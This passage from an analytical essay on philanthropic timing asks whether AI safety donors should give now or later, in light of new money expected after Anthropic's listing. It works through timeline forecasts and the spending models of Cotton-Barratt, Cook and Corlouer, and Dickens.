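Later donors can fund only projects they are willing to support, and their money may come with restrictions. Replies to Kaufman pointed out that much of the Anthropic equity is pledged to ordinary charities, and that the company's listing probably won't help campaigns to pause AI. For such a campaign, G may be close to 1 however much money reaches the field, in which case crowding gives its supporters no reason to hurry. A funder should therefore estimate growth for the particular project.

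Large funders also run short of staff. A Coefficient grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million to grants in the first year, and that without one the money usually sits in an account for another year. A reader objected that five organisations, including METR, could absorb an extra $10 million right away. The grantmaker answered that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it is waiting in Coefficient's queue, or because it has found new uses for money since its last grant. In those cases a small funder may be able to pay now for work that Coefficient would have liked to fund. But some gaps exist because the extra work doesn't meet Coefficient's standard for funding, or because the organisation wants a wider range of donors.

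A shortage of grantmakers stops large funders from spending more this year, but if it lasts, it will also slow the growth in spending that makes money scarce now compared with later. The shortage favours spending early only if funders hire enough people to clear the backlog by the time the new money arrives.

Finally, large funders may disagree with a small funder about what will happen. The two leaders of Coefficient's health work have different expectations about when transformative AI will arrive, and its spending schedule has to accommodate both views. A small funder who expects the money sooner than Coefficient does will think Coefficient has moved too little of its spending forward. That is a reason to give early only if the small funder's forecast is better, which is hard to know when Coefficient advises many of the other donors.

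The case for giving early is therefore strongest after a small funder foresees the money and before the large funders respond. Kaufman seems to have written during such a period. The same argument is weaker for a donor in December 2026, because Coefficient has already increased its AI safety commitments, partly in expectation of the new donors.

### If the money does not come

Kaufman listed three ways his forecast could fail. Anthropic might collapse, it might take a long time to go public with few chances for employees to sell shares before then, or the employees might want to fund different things. The calculation can include these risks as a probability p that others give only $1 million again next year. With logarithmic returns, a dollar given next year is worth p + (1 − p)/10 of a dollar given now, before investment returns. With investment returns of r = 20 per cent, giving now is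 better unless p is above about 81 per cent.

The break-even chance is so high because waiting can lose much more than giving now. If you give now and the money never comes, you miss a 20 per cent return. If you wait and the money does come, your gift does only about an eighth as much good as it would have done now. The break-even chance is lower when the expected increase is smaller. If the late money would only double the project's funding, giving now is better as long as p is below about two-thirds.

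One person who replied to Kaufman guessed that Anthropic had a 30 per cent chance of listing by the end of 2028 and a 50 per cent chance of never listing. It listed in November 2026, seven months before the median date in the prediction market that Kaufman quoted. It is still unclear what employees will fund, which worried Kaufman, and how much money there will be. By Canelakes's figures, the combined value of the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match fell by about $12 billion between the first day of trading and the following Monday.

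Kaufman's regret about 80,000 Hours is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the example was chosen in hindsight. Early donors to organisations that no large funder ever supported have no such regret, and they couldn't have known when they gave whether a large funder would follow.

A donor can also make some future donations early without committing everything. GiveWell's *Front-loading my personal giving this year* (2016) describes how Holden Karnofsky, a GiveWell co-founder, gave two years' worth of donations at once. His original reason was taxes, but he also thought that new donors might leave him with weaker opportunities later and that they were unlikely to get better. He didn't want to plan more than three years ahead because too much could change.

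Kaufman and his wife went further, drawing on their savings to give away 81 per cent of their 2025 income. He expects them to have given away the rest of their non-retirement savings by 2028. The later donors were part of the reason, but in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) he gives more weight to his belief that transformative AI is coming very quickly and there may not be much time left to influence it.

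## When the deadline may arrive before the money

If very powerful AI arrives in 2028, most of the money that early funders expect from governments, AI companies and their shareholders will come too late to pay for safety research, and today's small field will have done nearly all the work. If it arrives in 2045, today's work will be a small part of a much larger total, and diminishing returns will have made additional research less valuable. Saving money for later therefore helps only in the 2045 case, where additional research matters least, while spending it now helps in both.

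This is a reason to act early even under pooled returns, where a large increase in later funding doesn't otherwise favour either year. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned the argument into two small models. Both compare work aimed at roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at it arriving in 20 to 70 years. He left out longer timelines because current work would probably matter less in them.

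### If the later work comes regardless

In the first model, work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. The value of an extra unit of work is then the probability of the scenario multiplied by the chance that the unit solves the problem.

That chance depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows. Suppose making AI safe could take anything from 100 to 1 million researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 also raises it by 25 points, but takes ten times as much work. Success therefore rises with the logarithm of total effort, and the marginal value of a unit is proportional to 1 divided by the total. This gives

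value(soon) ÷ value(later) = [p(soon) ÷ p(later)] × [n(soon) ÷ n(later)] × [R(later) ÷ R(soon)]

where p is the probability of each scenario, n is how useful present work would be in it, and R is all the relevant effort the problem will have received by the time it needs a solution. The last ratio is the other way up because a larger total makes an extra unit worth less.

Work done now should be more useful if AI comes soon, because researchers have a better idea of what that AI will look like. A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt's announcement of the models, asked what such work would involve. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the most likely designs for AI, ways of containing it, and good data on human values. He added that all of these could turn out to be useless.

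Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios. Eight estimated the first after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other two without one. The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI is worth about three times as much, even though early AI is less than a quarter as likely by the median guess. The last two columns below change one ratio and keep the others at their medians.

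| Ratio | Range of guesses | Median | Answer at lowest guess | Answer at highest guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 | 2.6 | 25.5 |
| Usefulness of present work, soon to later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Total resources, later to soon | 1.4 to 30 | 10 | 0.46 | 9.9 |

Only the guesses about total resources can reverse the answer on their own, and those depend heavily on what late entrants will contribute.

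Uncertainty about the late entrants also weakens the case for early work. Cotton-Barratt notes that the calculation should use the expected value of 1/R, where R is the ratio of later to early resources. Suppose R is equally likely to be 2 or 18. The average of R is still 10, but the average of 1/2 and 1/18 is about 1/3.6, because an extra unit of resources is worth much more if little money comes. Replacing 10 with 3.6 reduces the answer from 3.3 to 1.2.

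The model compares two kinds of work that someone could do today, but a funder can also save. Money invested at 5 per cent for 20 years grows to 2.65 times its original value, but by then it can help only in the later scenario. Since 3.3 divided by 2.65 is 1.24, saving is better if work done in 20 years is more than 24 per cent more useful than work done now on the same problem. The nearsightedness Ord describes makes that quite likely. The first model therefore supports aiming today's research at early AI much more strongly than it supports saving nothing.

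### If early work causes the later work

In the second model, work on each problem grows exponentially, and extra work today increases all later work proportionally. Suppose a field has done 100 units of work and will have done 10,000 by the deadline. One more unit today makes the final total 10,001 in the first model and 10,100 in the second, because in the second a field that is 1 per cent larger today stays 1 per cent larger.

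With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase in resources is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The comparison therefore depends on the resources each problem has already received, not on the future total. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one. This gives a ratio of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one.

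So the answer can reverse if early work causes the later growth. If governments start to spend because AI has become impossible to ignore, their money dilutes early work, as in the first model. If they spend because early researchers built a field and trained the officials' advisers, early work deserves credit for part of what governments do. Starting from the first model's 3.3, the later scenario catches up if each unit of work aimed at it brings in about 2.3 further units and work aimed at early AI brings in none. Ord's guess that an hour of movement building could yield a hundred later hours is far above 2.3, but the return on most research grants probably isn't.

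Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions. He took the results as weak support for more work on early AI, and as firmer evidence that neither scenario is several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other. He warned that using another person's guesses might reverse the conclusion, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could change it substantially. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes a follow-up project to estimate the inputs properly, partly by looking at how well people had predicted the right response to earlier challenges.

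### What a 10 per cent chance is worth

The example in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* shows that the argument works even if the chance of an early deadline is small. Under pooled returns, a $200,000 gift to a project that gets $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year was worth 0.018 in either year. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI arrives before next year's work can count.

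- Giving now yields 0.1 × ln(1.2) + 0.9 × ln(11.2/11) = 0.034.
- Waiting yields 0.9 × ln(11.2/11) = 0.016.

Giving now does about twice as much good as giving later. The risk of being too late would by itself put giving now ahead by only 11 per cent. Most of the gap comes from the possibility that the project never gets more than this year's money, in which case the same gift is worth ten times as much.

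The risk that the late money never comes doesn't have this effect, because a donor who waited can still give the $200,000, and the project will need it more. An early deadline is worse because it removes both the late money and the donor's chance to give.

For a small gift with logarithmic returns, the rule is to spend now if

q ÷ (1 − q) > r × (E ÷ T)

where q is the chance that the deadline comes before the late money can help, r is the return on savings over the whole wait, E is everyone's effort before the late money and T is the total including it. In the example E ÷ T is 1/11, so with a 20 per cent return a funder should spend now if q is above 1.8 per cent. If others were going to give only $1 million next year, E ÷ T would be one-half and q would have to exceed 9.1 per cent. Expecting a lot of late money therefore lowers the risk of an early deadline that is enough to justify acting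 now. With the returns exponent η, (E ÷ T) becomes (E ÷ T)^(1−η), and the late money makes less difference.

### Whether late-funded research would finish in time

To estimate q, a funder needs to know when the research will be finished as well as when the money will arrive. Suppose a typical project takes two years. A grant made in early 2027 then produces results by the end of 2028. Anthropic's founders may not be able to sell shares until late 2027, and donors then have to choose what to fund. If the new money reaches projects by the end of 2030, they finish by the end of 2032.

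The two-year figure is an assumption, and some work is much slower. Ord's *Broad Timelines* allows about five years for a book to have real impact. But late money could become useful faster than in the past if AI systems can do the research, because funders could then buy labour without hiring anyone.

Neither project helps if the deadline comes before 2029, and both help if it comes after 2032. So q is the chance that the deadline falls between 2029 and 2032, given that it hasn't come before 2029.

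Forecasts of that date now differ widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its estimates sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by some point in 2027 an AI company would probably choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The main evidence for them is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up due to AI.

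In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI research is speeding up but doubts that this is strong evidence for the later step, in which AI masters other fields. AI that can do AI research may still lack the data it needs for that step. He also thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of the speed-up as AI labour does.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, gives much later dates. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, said 2047. The survey predates METR's estimate, and its respondents may be too cautious.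 Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

None of these dates is exactly the deadline. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. An essay in Multiplier replaces the single deadline with important decisions spread over time, some of which people have probably already made. It reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, endorsed placing 15 per cent of these decisions' importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent afterwards. He expects the automation of AI research noticeably earlier, with a 50 per cent chance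 by March 2031.

The table gives the value of q under three of these views. The second and third rows spread the probability evenly between the dates the forecasters gave, which may put too much of the experts' probability in the early years.

| View | Before 2029 | 2029 to 2032 | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's weights | 15% | 25% | 29% |
| Ord's distribution | 9% | 18% | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 4% | 6% | 6% |

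Money saved over those four years grows by 22 per cent at a yearly return of 5 per cent, or by 107 per cent at 20 per cent. If the late money multiplies the total by 11, as in the example, spending now is better when q is above these levels:

| Returns | 5% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| η = 0.3 | 3.9% | 16.7% |
| η = 0.5 | 6.1% | 24.5% |
| η = 0.7 | 9.5% | 34.3% |

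Under any of the three forecasts, a funder who earns 5 per cent a year and thinks η is 0.3 or lower should spend now. For a funder who earns 20 per cent, the experts' 6 per cent is never high enough to justify spending now, but Greenblatt's 29 per cent is, unless η is well above 0.5. The answer also depends on how much money arrives late. If it only doubled the total, the first figure in the table would rise from 1.9 to 9.7 per cent.

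If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, even a two-year grant made today may finish too late. Funders should then compare saving with funding work that produces results within a few months. For such work, q is probably at least 35 per cent, which is above every level in the table. But an early funder benefits only by finding projects that can finish that quickly.

These forecasts also make the 2015 probabilities out of date. More than half of Cotton-Barratt's 20-year window has passed, and the probability ratio of 0.22 looks too low on any of the short forecasts. With the old guess about past work, the second model favours the early-AI scenario once that ratio exceeds one-third. Greenblatt's weights, split at the end of 2032, give a ratio of 0.67. But the guess about past work is also out of date, so this only suggests that the second model no longer clearly favours the later scenario.

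### Researchers and funders get different answers

Contributing a large share of a small total helps only if the contribution arrives in time. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that this affects researchers and funders differently. If AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, the shortage will be of people, because new projects won't have time to hire and train them. Experienced researchers who can start at once should therefore plan for short timelines. Funders should give more weight to scenarios where this automation happens around 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year. That is less of a problem for someone with $10 million, who can pay existing teams to do more work.

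MacAskill and Taylor also consider how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover, a factor that Cotton-Barratt's models leave out. They estimate that this future would be 30 to 50 per cent better if the automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. By that estimate, if both dates are equally likely, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points there. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure of their estimate, and say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have put the 2027 scenario first.

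Researchers often have to choose between working and training. Multiplier considers a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027 and makes its holder 40 per cent more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. Using Greenblatt's weights alone, working throughout scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. The essay then triples the weight of the years before 2029, when few others are working on the problem and it is easier to know what to aim at, and cuts the weight after 2036 to a third. Rescaled to add up to 100, the weights are about 44, 24, 19 and 13, so working now scores 87 and the degree 61. The adjusted weights reverse the result, but the adjustments come from a crude reuse of answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

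People may also avoid this work for reasons that have little to do with its value. Cotton-Barratt observed that if AI has a 1 per cent chance of coming soon and doesn't come, the chance will look close to zero in hindsight. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on a project that will probably look like a waste afterwards. However, Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that someone who prepares for early AI can switch to longer plans if it doesn't arrive, while switching the other way is much harder. Building a community is an exception, since nobody can rush it at the end.

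### If the deadline is known

Suppose everyone knew that very powerful AI would arrive in 2045. The late entrants would have plenty of time to contribute, q would be zero, and the deadline would give an early funder no reason to hurry. Under pooled returns, any positive return on savings would then favour waiting. Early spending might still be better because research has to happen in stages or because each year has its own diminishing returns, but those reasons would have to justify it on their own.

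The late money is also irrelevant if the deadline is known to be very early. If only this year's work could count, a funder should spend everything this year, whether others planned to give $1 million or $10 billion next year. Under pooled returns, a forecast of late money affects the timing only when the deadline might come either before or after the money arrives.

For that reason the argument could weaken quickly. Mowshowitz points out that AI companies or governments may agree to slow or pause development, which would push the dates back. A funder who earns 5 per cent a year, believes η is 0.3 and puts q at 20 per cent should spend now. If a credible pause reduced q to 3 per cent, below the break-even level of 3.9 per cent, the same funder should save any remaining money, unless there were other reasons to spend it early.

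## Adding outside spending to a model of the best spending schedule

A small donor can decide when to give by comparing two dates, but a funder large enough to face diminishing returns needs to work out how much to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated these amounts for AI safety as a whole. Their model leaves out most of what late entrants would do, but its equations show fairly clearly where to add the missing terms.

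### One funder, two stocks and a success curve

The model has a single funder who controls all the money earmarked for reducing risks from AI. This funder spends x a year on research and z a year on influence over how companies develop AI, and invests the rest. Spending builds up a stock of research, R, and a stock of influence, I, and both lose value over time. With the authors' best guesses for most of the constants, and dM/dt meaning the yearly change in money, the equations are:

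- Money: dM/dt = rM − x − z
- Research: dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- Influence: dI/dt = c(t) × z^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I
- Preparedness: S = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)
- Chance of success if AGI arrives at time t: Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))
- Quantity to maximise: U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Doubling research spending produces 23 per cent more research that year, and doubling influence spending produces 15 per cent more influence. Research goes out of date slowly, while influence has a half-life of less than three years. The factor c(t) stands for competition. Preparedness combines the stocks of research and influence, and more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other.

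The success curve is flat when preparedness is very low, steep in the middle and flat again near certainty. Its steepness is set by l and its midpoint by S₀. The formula on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website omits the reciprocal, which would make every probability greater than 1. The last line averages the chance of success over possible arrival dates, weighting each date by its probability p(t) and applying a 2 per cent discount rate for other disasters. A computer then searches for the values of x and z in each year that maximise U.

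The table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should spend each year up to 2030. The percentages in the first column are the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were together spending at most 3 per cent of their capital a year, should spend at least 5 per cent, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. The bottom row varies most because of the success curve. A funder far down the flat part of the curve, with decades to go, does better by saving until there is enough money to reach the steep part. With AGI expected by 2030, there isn't enough time to save that much.

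These results are from 2022, and the inputs are dated. The model starts with $4 billion, and Coefficient Giving alone is on track to commit more than a quarter of that in 2026. The model also has about 40 inputs, and Cook reports thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". In November 2022 he drew nearly all of them at random instead of fixing them. With random inputs, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. The upper end of the headline range therefore depends on being fairly confident of an early date.

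### Competition and new donors

The model accounts for other people mainly through c(t), the influence that a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook and Corlouer put it at 0.9 in 2017 and 0.6 in 2022, and assumed that it would eventually fall to 0.02, making influence 50 times as expensive as in 2015. c(t) falls because more groups try to influence AI developers and there are more developers to influence.

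This is price crowding, and it can change a schedule a lot. With an exponent of 0.2, the best amount to spend on influence varies with c to the power 1.25, other things being equal. A fall in c from 0.6 to 0.02 would cut that amount to about a seventieth. But influence bought early fades. Only 29 per cent of the influence bought today is left after five years, so buying it five years ahead makes sense only if its price will rise more than 3.5-fold by then, even before counting the interest the money could have earned.

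The competition factor represents outsiders only as rivals. If a government hired hundreds of capable safety officials, influence would become more expensive in the model, but the officials' work would add nothing to preparedness. This is a poor description of most late entrants in a forecast of safety spending, though it may be reasonable for companies lobbying against regulation.

New donors enter the model less visibly, through the return on savings, r. Cook and Corlouer set r at 20 per cent for the early years, falling towards 8.5 per cent, because the total wealth of donors connected to effective altruism had grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2015. More than half of the 2022 total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose wealth did not come from earlier donors' savings. Counting his wealth as a return on those savings makes saving look too attractive, because in the model, spending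 a dollar today also gives up that dollar's share of the money future donors will bring.

A two-period example shows the size of the error. A funder has $100 million to divide between now and later, each period's research equals spending to the power 0.3, and the deadline is sure to come after both periods. If savings earn 20 per cent between the periods, later spending should be 1.2^(1/0.7), or 1.30, times present spending, so the funder should spend $48 million now. If savings instead earn only 5 per cent and new donors add $15 million later whatever the funder does, saving everything would still leave $120 million for later, but the funder should spend $57 million now.

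The authors suggest a similar correction, adding a term Φ(t) for new money to the first equation. They tried a steady flow of new funders in preliminary experiments and doubted that it would change the recommendations much. That seems right for a modest flow. In the two-period example, however, if new donors bring more than $107 million, it is best to spend the whole $100 million now. The effect would be weaker over many years, because the funder could spread the new money out too. Φ(t) also covers only donors who hand their money to the single funder, so it can't represent a government with its own plans.

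### The research that other people pay for

The research equation has no term for work that the funder didn't pay for. Cook and Corlouer expect this to be the model's biggest weakness, especially for people who think AGI is a long way off. They suggest several workarounds.

One way to add outside spending is to let the research stock grow by itself, in proportion to its size. Outside research then depends on the funder's own earlier work, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model, so the funder gets credit for work that governments might have paid for anyway. Research also grows without limit unless another constant slows it down. Another way is to raise the discount rate to allow for the chance that someone else solves the problem first. The funder then sees no sign that others are making progress until they have solved the problem.

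They also mention a very different model, in which the funder only speeds up research that would happen anyway. Suppose others will be doing 100 units of research a year when the problem is nearly solved. An extra 10 units then bring the solution forward by about five weeks. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, there is roughly a 1 per cent chance that the deadline falls within those five weeks, which is the chance that the extra work makes the solution arrive in time. The 10 units have the same value whether the funder does them in 2027 or 2030, so this is a form of pooled returns. Faster outside research makes early and late work less valuable by the same proportion.

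The simplest proposal adds a term y to the research equation, giving x^η + y, where y is outside research. Outside spending can instead go inside the returns term, giving (x + y)^η, where y is in dollars. These two forms can produce very different schedules.

### A shared curve or separate curves

In this example, the same funder has $100 million and earns a 20 per cent return, and others spend $100 million now. The table shows how much the funder should spend now for different forecasts of what others will spend later.

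| Others' later spending | Shared curve, (x + y)^0.3 | Separate curves, x^0.3 + y |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $36 million | $48 million |
| $150 million | $56 million | $48 million |
| $200 million | $76 million | $48 million |
| $260 million or more | $100 million | $48 million |

If the funder and outside spenders share one curve of diminishing returns, late outside spending uses up the best opportunities in the later period. As that spending grows, the funder saves less for the later period and eventually nothing. If they have separate curves, the funder's first dollar in any period is extremely productive however much others spend, so the best plan always saves some money for later. The forecast of late outside spending then has no effect on the schedule, as long as the deadline is certain to come after both periods.

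The shared curve fits an early funder who pays for the same kinds of project as the late entrants and recruits from the same pool of researchers, while separate curves fit one whose projects the late entrants would never support. Separate curves give an odd result when the work is similar. Under them, two funders with $50 million each produce 62 per cent more research than one funder with $100 million, even if both pay the same laboratories.

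A model can combine the two by putting only the overlapping part of outside spending inside the brackets and adding the rest separately. If a quarter of outside spending overlaps, the funder should spend everything now only if others will later spend at least about $650 million, instead of $260 million.

The exponent could also change over time. Forethought's case for saving includes the possibility that AI workers will remove the hiring bottleneck that makes organisations hard to expand. If so, returns in the later period would diminish more slowly, and spending by late entrants would reduce them less. Cook and Corlouer keep their exponents constant, though they expect these to change as grantmakers build up the field's capacity.

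The example also tests the paper's remark that, to a first approximation, outside research can be ignored if there is little of it, and the funder's own schedule doesn't matter if there is a lot. The first part holds up well. If others spend only $1 million in each period, the best amount to spend now changes by about $0.1 million, even with a shared curve.

How much the timing of a funder's spending matters depends on whether one counts the whole field's research or only the funder's contribution. Suppose a funder has $100 million, and others will spend $100 million now and $1 billion later. If the funder's spending and theirs share a curve of diminishing returns, spending the funder's money now instead of later raises the field's total research by only 5 per cent. But the funder's own contribution is more than three times as large as it would be later, and that difference should matter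 to someone deciding what to do with $100 million.

The remark also doesn't cover the situation that early funders now expect, in which outside spending grows from fairly little today to a lot in a few years, because it only considers whether outsiders spend "little" or "a lot". If others spend $1 million now and $1 billion later, the best schedule under the shared curve is to spend everything now, compared with spending $48 million now when there are no outsiders.

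### When late entrants make early work more valuable

The success curve can have the opposite effect to dilution. The gain from one more unit of preparedness is proportional to Q(1 − Q), which is 0.09 when the chance of success is 10 per cent, 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.05 at 95 per cent. If late entrants raise the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent, each unit of research becomes 2.8 times as valuable, because the total effort is then nearly enough. If they raise it to 95 per cent, each unit is worth about half as much as it would be without them.

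Early research is still in the stock when the late entrants arrive, so their work can make it more valuable. Suppose the deadline is sure to come after the late money, which multiplies total spending in the later period by ten and raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent. With a shared curve and η = 0.3, dilution cuts the research that a later dollar buys to a fifth. The steeper success curve makes that research 2.8 times as valuable, so a later dollar is worth 0.55 times what it would be without the late money. A dollar spent now avoids the dilution and becomes worth 2.8 times as much. This makes the case for front-loading stronger than dilution alone does, because the early funder's money also does more good than it would if nobody else were coming.

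With separate curves, the effect on timing is smaller and can be in the opposite direction. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the deadline comes before the later period, while the chance of success is still 10 per cent. The funder again has $100 million and earns a 20 per cent return, and is too small to change the chance of success noticeably.

| Chance of success after late entrants' work | Value of a unit of research now | Value of a unit later | Best amount to spend now |
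|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no late entrants) | 0.090 | 0.072 | $56 million |
| 50% | 0.218 | 0.200 | $51 million |
| 95% | 0.056 | 0.038 | $62 million |
| 99% | 0.026 | 0.008 | $83 million |

Late entrants who raise the chance of success to 50 per cent more than double the value of early research, but they increase the value of later research slightly more, so the funder should save a little more than it would without them. If late entrants make success almost certain, the funder should mostly prepare for an early deadline, because the work is still badly needed only in that case.

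Cook and Corlouer advise setting Q to the chance of success in worlds where effort could make a difference, which can differ a lot from a person's overall optimism. Suppose someone sees an 80 per cent chance that AI will go well whatever anyone does, and a 50 per cent chance that it will go well in the remaining cases. Their overall estimate is 90 per cent, but they should set Q to 50 per cent.

A higher chance of success doesn't by itself make another dollar worth more, so this effect is easy to overstate. The paper reports results for different amounts of starting money, which provide a test. Going from $400 million to $2 billion raised the discounted chance of success by about 0.8 percentage points per extra $100 million, while going from $6 billion to $40 billion raised it by only 0.08 points per extra $100 million. In that test, all the money belongs to one funder and shares the same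 curves, and diminishing returns outweigh the benefit of reaching the steep part of the success curve.

The factor of 2.8 also depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who divides an AI company's computing power between safety research, capability research and customers. In this model, safety knowledge reduces every later hazard by some proportion, so knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger. If a unit of research cuts the total hazard H by a fixed percentage in such a model, its value is proportional to H × e^(−H). This is 0.23 at a 10 per cent chance of survival, 0.35 at 50 per cent and 0.05 at 95 per cent. Late entrants who raise the chance of survival from 10 to 50 per cent then make early work 1.5 times as valuable, instead of 2.8 times. Gan also finds that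 extra computing power for safety achieves relatively little when much safety progress would happen without it.

### Michael Dickens's models

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Michael Dickens, 2021) also assumes a single funder, with "we" meaning all donors to AI safety research. In the model, AI goes well if total research by the time AGI arrives exceeds some unknown requirement. The best spending rate peaks at about 3 per cent a year if the median date for AGI is 2050, and at about 5 per cent if it is only a decade away. These rates are lower than Cook and Corlouer's partly because Dickens also values money left over after AGI. In an earlier draft that gave this money no value, the funder spent a much larger share.

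Outside spending is easy to add to this model. The model assumes that any amount of money becomes research at once, so returns are pooled, and the modeller can subtract what others will spend from the requirement. If safety needs $10 billion of research and others will provide $6 billion in time, the funder has to provide $4 billion. An extra dollar is valuable if the total is likely to fall just short, so outside spending affects the value of the funder's money only by changing the chance of success, much as it does with separate curves.

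Dickens included outside spending in an earlier, simpler model, *Giving now vs later for existential risk* (2020). It compares spending $1 billion now with investing it for a century, assuming that the baseline risk of extinction is 0.2 per cent a year and that $10 million is enough to halve it. Without outside spending, giving now is better only if investments earn less than about 0.2 per cent a year after inflation. This break-even return rises to 1.2 per cent if the rest of the world will spend $10 billion a century from now, and to 5.5 per cent if it will spend $1 trillion.

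Dickens explains that the outsiders' work is useful only if the world survives until they do it, and giving now makes that more likely. Late entrants can make early work more valuable in this way too, but only if early spending reduces the risk before they arrive and the reduction is permanent. The break-even return is also much lower if the risk is hard to reduce. If halving the risk costs $100 billion, even $1 trillion of outside spending raises the break-even return only to 1.2 per cent.

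A later post, *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, also omits outside spending. Dickens aims to give equal amounts each year until AI makes donations irrelevant, because he isn't sure whether the compounding effects of early gifts matter more than the better information behind late ones. If AI is equally likely to make donations irrelevant in five years or ten, he would give 15 per cent of his starting wealth a year for five years and then 5 per cent a year. With a median of seven years, the model's recommended rate starts at about 20 per cent. One reader replied that their donations depend heavily on expecting other people to give more.

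### Whether one planner is a reasonable assumption

Philip Trammell, whose work on patient philanthropists deals with funders who react to one another, commented on Cook and Corlouer's model. He thought it was largely on the right track for someone who controlled the entire AI safety budget, as long as other actors, such as AI developers, would behave the same way whatever that person did. A funder who controls only part of the budget is in a game, where others may respond to each decision, and games quickly become too hard to solve as a modeller adds detail. He wasn't sure which description fit AI safety better.

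Trammell also thought the model had errors large enough to make its numbers unreliable. His example was the "fire alarm", an optional feature in which the funder learns that AGI is close and spends some of the remaining money quickly. To represent worse returns after the alarm, the model lowers the exponent for research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. But the comparison between spending before and after the alarm depends on the unit of money. If the funder spends $1 billion and the unit is $1 million, the results are 1,000^0.3 = 7.9 before the alarm and 1,000^0.05 = 1.4 after it. If the unit is $1 billion, both results are 1, and spending after the alarm looks just as good.

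Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so the error doesn't affect them. He proposed that a future version use the same exponent throughout and multiply the later term by a constant. Anyone adding outside spending needs the same precaution. If government money has an exponent of 0.5 and the funder's has 0.3, the relative value of the two will depend on the currency unit unless each term has its own multiplier.

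On the larger objection, Cook accepted that assuming a single actor was less accurate for this field than for research on preventing AI from causing vast suffering, which he first had in mind and which had essentially one large funder. He still thought the assumption worked well enough, because funders shared the goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe and he doubted that their work changed AI companies' behaviour much.

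That defence was stronger in 2022, when two people held more than three-quarters of the money in the estimate. The money now expected belongs to many more people, who won't all follow one adviser. Governments and companies also have other goals. Even funders who share a goal may still save their money when another funder has already paid for the most urgent work.

Both ways of adding y treat outside spending as a forecast that the funder can't change. This is probably a fair approximation for someone with $10 million, since few governments will revise a budget because of a grant that size. It is much less reasonable for Coefficient Giving, whose decisions other donors watch and sometimes follow.

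## Modelling funders who differ in patience

Funders who respond to one another may also differ in how long they are willing to wait. Suppose two funders support the same cause, but one discounts future results at 4 per cent a year and the other at 0.5 per cent. On its own, the patient funder would spread its money over centuries. But if the impatient funder is spending quickly, the patient one can let it pay for the early years and save its own money until the impatient funder's runs out. The impatient funder can anticipate this and may spend even faster as a result.

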